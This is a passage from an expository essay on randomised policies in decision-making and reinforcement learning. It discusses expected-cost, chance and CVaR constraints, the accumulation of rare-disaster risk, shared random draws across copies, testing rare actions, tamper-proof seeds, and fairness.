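The simplest remedy is to randomise only over policies that are acceptable on their own. If every policy in a lottery meets a cap on expected harm, the lottery meets it too. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to prove that an average of its safe policies is safe. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies a stricter test to every action. An action is safe only if its immediate cost is within the threshold and every situation it can lead to also offers a safe action. A lottery over such actions therefore can't lead to a situation with no safe action.

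Another remedy is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of harm instead of its average amount. A joint chance constraint applies to the whole run. If $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\delta$ is the tolerated risk, it requires

$$P(S_t \text{ is safe at every step } t)\ge 1-\delta.$$

A stage-wise constraint limits the risk at each step separately, which can be much weaker than a joint constraint, which limits the risk over the whole run. If every step has an independent 1 per cent chance of harm, a run of 100 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding harm. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, therefore recommend the joint constraint for tasks of limited length.

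But a chance constraint doesn't rule out the company's mixture of careful and reckless driving. If a trip has at most one accident, the chance of an accident equals the average number of accidents per trip. Schmid and colleagues prove that the best policy under a joint chance constraint can be a mixture of two deterministic policies, each of which only needs to track whether the run has been safe so far. Once a run is unsafe, further harm doesn't count towards the constraint. Schmid and colleagues warn that such policies can be "controversial", because when every safe action scores poorly on the objective, the best policy may choose actions that are likely to be unsafe. The company can rule out its mixture by applying the limit to each driving policy separately.

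Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 100.

The table applies these limits to the earlier workshop example. The fast method produces 10 units of output and 1 unit of harm per job, while the slow method produces 4 units of output and no harm.

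| Limit | Largest share of fast jobs | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm of at most 0.25 | 25% | 5.50 |
| Average harm in the worst tenth of jobs of at most 0.25 | 2.5% | 4.15 |
| Chance of any harm of at most 1% | 1% | 4.06 |
| Harm of at most 0.25 in every job | 0% | 4.00 |

The fraction $\alpha$ has to be small enough for the average over the worst outcomes to reflect the harm in question. In the delivery company's case, the worst tenth of trips includes every crash, but 99 per cent of those trips are free of accidents, so the average is only 0.01 accidents per trip, compared with 1 in the worst thousandth.

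A lottery can exceed a limit on CVaR even when every policy in it meets that limit, which cannot happen with a limit on the average. Suppose one policy always costs 25, and another costs 250 in one run out of 100 and nothing otherwise. The worst tenth of runs costs 25 on average under either policy, but 36.25 if a fair coin decides between them. Compared with the second policy, the lottery has half as many runs that cost 250, but the other runs in its worst tenth cost 25 instead of nothing. A designer who would accept either policy may not mind this, but one who has promised to limit CVaR has to check the lottery as a whole.

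Tetteh and Fleming measured the tails of the cost distributions for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. Across nine combinations of algorithm and task, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies exceeded the budget on average. The exception had an average cost of 19 against the budget of 25, but its worst tenth averaged 139. All the policies chose actions deterministically in these tests, so the variation came from the random layout of each task and not from randomising.

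A tail limit can also be very hard to meet. On navigation tasks with many hazards, Tetteh and Fleming found no method that kept the tail within the limit, and stronger penalties mostly made the agent stop doing the task. On tasks where a simulated robot had to move without going too fast, several methods kept the tail within the limit and still performed well.

### Rare draws and repetition

If a lottery has a 0.001 chance of a disaster in each run, its chance of at least one disaster in $N$ independent runs is

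$$1-0.999^N.$$

If each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent after 1,000 runs and 99.995 per cent after 10,000. A designer who wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any disaster in 10,000 runs has to keep the chance per run to about one in a million.

It is safer to exclude a disastrous action completely than to make it rare. Several of the rules described earlier don't exclude such actions by themselves. A rule that makes worse actions exponentially less likely still gives every action some chance. A quantilizer that picks a harmful plan with probability 1 in 100,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of picking it at least once in 100,000 independent draws.

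Hayes and colleagues give a similar warning for problems with several objectives. They advise a reservoir's operator never to consider a randomised policy that might open the dam gates and drain all the water, however good its other results, because of the danger to a nearby town. They recommend a deterministic policy instead. A randomised policy that opened the gates with probability 1 in 10,000 each day would have about a two-in-three chance of causing a disaster within 30 years.

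The recommendation to use a deterministic policy is safe only if that policy never drains the reservoir either. A fixed rule could open the gates whenever a faulty sensor gave a certain reading, while a lottery between two modest releases might be harmless. The operator should therefore first remove the dangerous action from the policy's options. Banning lotteries makes more sense as an extra precaution when nobody has checked every action the policy might draw.

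Randomness caused a milder problem in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). The best exploration policies under a safety constraint were usually randomised, but in experiments they sometimes wandered and explored inefficiently. The researchers replaced the random choices with fixed ones, choosing the safer option.

### One draw for every copy

When many copies of a system use the same policy, they can share one draw or each make their own. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and a lottery gives each one a 1 per cent chance of using a setting that makes it fail. The company could instead assign the setting to exactly ten machines.

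| Method | Average number of failures | Chance of no failures | Chance of more than 30 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 10 | 0.004% | less than one in a million |
| One shared draw | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| Fixed allotment | 10 | 0% | 0% |

Separate draws are better when people can cope with a few failures but not with many at once. If the machines are ventilators in different hospitals, staff can replace ten failed ones but not 1,000. Separate draws are also better when machines back each other up. Two pumps that each fail with probability 0.01 both fail one time in 10,000 if their draws are independent, but one time in 100 if they share a draw.

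A shared draw is better when one failure does nearly all the damage. If every machine holds the same secret and any failure reveals it, separate draws almost guarantee a leak, while a shared draw causes one only 1 per cent of the time. If the harms add up, the expected total is the same in every case, and the choice depends on how much variation people can tolerate.

Sharing a random draw can also cause harm when each draw affects a person. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, discuss an argument by Creel and Hellman about employers who all use the same software to screen job applicants. An applicant whom one employer rejects arbitrarily can usually apply elsewhere, but shared software could reject them everywhere. If an applicant has an even chance with each of ten employers, all ten reject them about one time in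 1,000 with separate draws and half the time with a shared draw.

Copies can share random draws by accident. Most software produces its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so copies that start with the same seed and follow the same steps produce the same numbers. Engineers who want independent draws have to give each copy its own seed.

A fixed allotment gives the company the most control over the number of failures, but people may try to find out which machine has which setting. In *Randomized Classifiers vs Human Decision-Makers*, Erdélyi, Erdélyi and Estivill-Castro (2021) raise this problem for decisions about people. If each machine always makes the same choice, people will look for the one that favours them, so the operator has to keep the settings secret. Erdélyi et al. prefer machines that each randomise.

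### Testing for rare actions

Randomisation makes rare faults harder to find. If an action has probability $p$ in each independent run, it fails to appear in $n$ runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac3p.$$

If an action never occurs in $n$ test runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its probability per run is at most about $3/n$ (the rule of three). At that confidence, it takes 299 runs without the action to show that the probability is below 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, and about three million for one in a million. The result applies only if the tests resemble real use.

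Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy 100 times. A hundred runs without a bad outcome would still be consistent with a 3 per cent chance of one per run, so tests of that size can reveal frequent bad outcomes but can't rule out a rare disaster. Testing with fixed actions, as they did, also wouldn't be enough for a system that chooses its actions at random in use, because the tests might never include a dangerous action that the system could choose.

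Testers can save a lot of work by looking at the odds directly and forcing the system to use each option. In the delivery company's case, testers need 2,995 trips under the mixture for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a crash, but only 29 if they use the reckless policy on every trip. A tester who sees only the system's behaviour can't do this, so a designer should provide a way to select each option by hand.

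Forced tests work best when the lottery has a short list of options. If it draws again at every step, there may be too many sequences to test, and two actions that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. The designer can then restrict the lottery to actions that pass the step-wise test, or draw once from a small set of complete policies.

### Preventing secret redraws

It can be hard to tell whether anyone tampered with a draw, because one that was secretly repeated until it gave the desired result looks like any other. Suppose an official holds a lottery in which a friend has a 5 per cent chance of winning. If the official can secretly repeat the draw, the friend has a better than even chance of winning within 14 attempts, and a 90 per cent chance within 45.

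A committed public seed prevents this:

1. The official publishes the options, their odds and the program that will make the draw.
2. The official also names a future source for the seed that nobody can predict or control, such as the winning numbers in a particular national lottery.
3. When those numbers appear, anyone can run the program and check the result.

The order matters because an official who sees the seed first can rearrange the options to suit the friend. An official who chooses the seed privately can also cheat, even if they publish a coded fingerprint of it before the draw. The fingerprint prevents them from changing the seed later, but they may already have tried thousands of seeds before choosing one.

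Several people with opposing interests can instead create the seed together. Each privately chooses a random number from 0 to 999,999 and publishes a fingerprint of it that the others can't decode. They then all reveal their numbers, add them up and use the last six digits of the total as the seed. One honest participant is enough to make the result unpredictable. But someone who dislikes the result they see emerging might refuse to reveal their number, so the rules need to cover that case.

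If people could gain by predicting a random draw, the seed must stay secret until the decision is final. Erdélyi and colleagues imagine car owners trying to break the code that produces their cars' random choices, and law firms doing the same with AI judges. They discuss hardware that generates random numbers from physical noise, which is usually harder to predict. But nobody can regenerate those numbers later, so investigators may need large logs to reconstruct an accident. The log should record the odds as well as the result, since a bad outcome could come from bad luck or from a lottery that should never have included that option.

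### Treating like cases alike

A lottery can give two people with identical records opposite results. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) mentions the common view that people with similar features should get similar outcomes. A fair lottery does treat them alike in one sense, because it gives equal claims an equal chance. But this defence is much weaker when the decision-maker already has information that distinguishes people's claims.

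*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) describes how a lottery can waste such information. Suppose a lender misjudges 20 per cent of applicants in one group and 10 per cent in another. It can make the error rates equal by picking a quarter of the second group at random, regardless of how hard they are to judge, and deciding each of their applications by a fair coin toss instead of by what it knows about them. The second group's error rate rises to 20 per cent, and the first group gains nothing. The lender would do better to collect more information about the first group.

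In other cases a lottery improves decisions under a fairness rule. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example using demographic parity, which requires the same acceptance rate in every group. Only two deterministic classifiers satisfy the rule, one that accepts everyone and one that rejects everyone, and each is wrong half the time. A randomised classifier that satisfies it is wrong only three times in eight.

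Randomising can also treat similar people more alike than a strict cutoff does. Under a cutoff of 650 points, a lender rejects an applicant with 649 and accepts one with 651. If the chance of acceptance instead rises by one percentage point for each point near the cutoff, those applicants have chances of 49 and 51 per cent. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) tested randomised classifiers on credit data, using a ratio that is lower when a classifier treats similar people more alike. The ratio was 3.41 for a deterministic classifier and 0.87 for a randomised one with the same accuracy score of 0.986. More randomisation reduced the ratio to 0.09 and the accuracy score to 0.975. Someone could still object that similar people get different results, because the ratio compares only their chances.

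Erdélyi and colleagues apply the fairness argument to life-and-death decisions, using the example of a driverless car that must harm either its two passengers or six pedestrians when there is no way to tell which group caused the danger. They treat the choice as a game against an opponent who decides who is at fault, and conclude that the passengers should have a one-in-four chance of being spared. If everyone in the harmed group dies, this keeps the expected number of innocent deaths to 1.5 whoever is at fault, compared with up to 2 if the car always sacrifices the passengers. But it raises the expected total number of deaths from 2 to 3, so anyone who mainly wants to save lives should reject this lottery.

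They also surveyed 53 teachers, 124 people online, 17 visitors to a university open day and 13 academics, and concluded that society seems inclined to accept random choices by machines. Respondents strongly favoured using a computer to choose at random which passenger should leave a flight, but were more reluctant when the choice was which pedestrian to harm. However, these questions assumed that the choice would be random and asked whether a person or a computer should make it, so the answers show trust in computers' random numbers more than support for lotteries.

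Meyer and colleagues asked 358 adults in the United States how to decide cases where two equally good AI models disagreed. Participants compared methods in pairs. They preferred random choice in 27.9 per cent of the comparisons that included it, and a human expert in 79.5 per cent of those that included one. Random choice was more popular when the decision gave out a reward than when it imposed a punishment, and people often suggested it themselves for flight upgrades. A designer therefore can't assume that people will accept a lottery just because it gives everyone the same chance.

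### Deciding whether a rule should randomise

A designer can work through these questions in order:

1. **Would every option be acceptable if it came up?** Remove any that wouldn't be, however small their chance. For a chain of decisions, check what each action can lead to.
2. **Do the objectives have to balance on average or in every run?** If they have to balance in every run, use the best fixed policy, unless an opponent could exploit it or the decision-maker can't remember enough to follow it.
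3. **How much does the lottery gain?** Compare it with the best compromise and, for repeated choices, with a timetable. If the gain is small, use the fixed rule, which is easier to test and explain.
4. **What could happen over the whole period of use?** Calculate the chance of the worst result across all runs and all copies, then decide whether the copies should share a draw.
5. **Does the draw decide what a particular person gets?** If so, use a lottery only when the claims are equal or the available information can't separate them, and ask the people affected whether they would accept it.
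6. **Can an outsider check the draw?** Publish the odds in advance unless an opponent could exploit them, commit to a seed that nobody controls, keep a log, and test each option separately.
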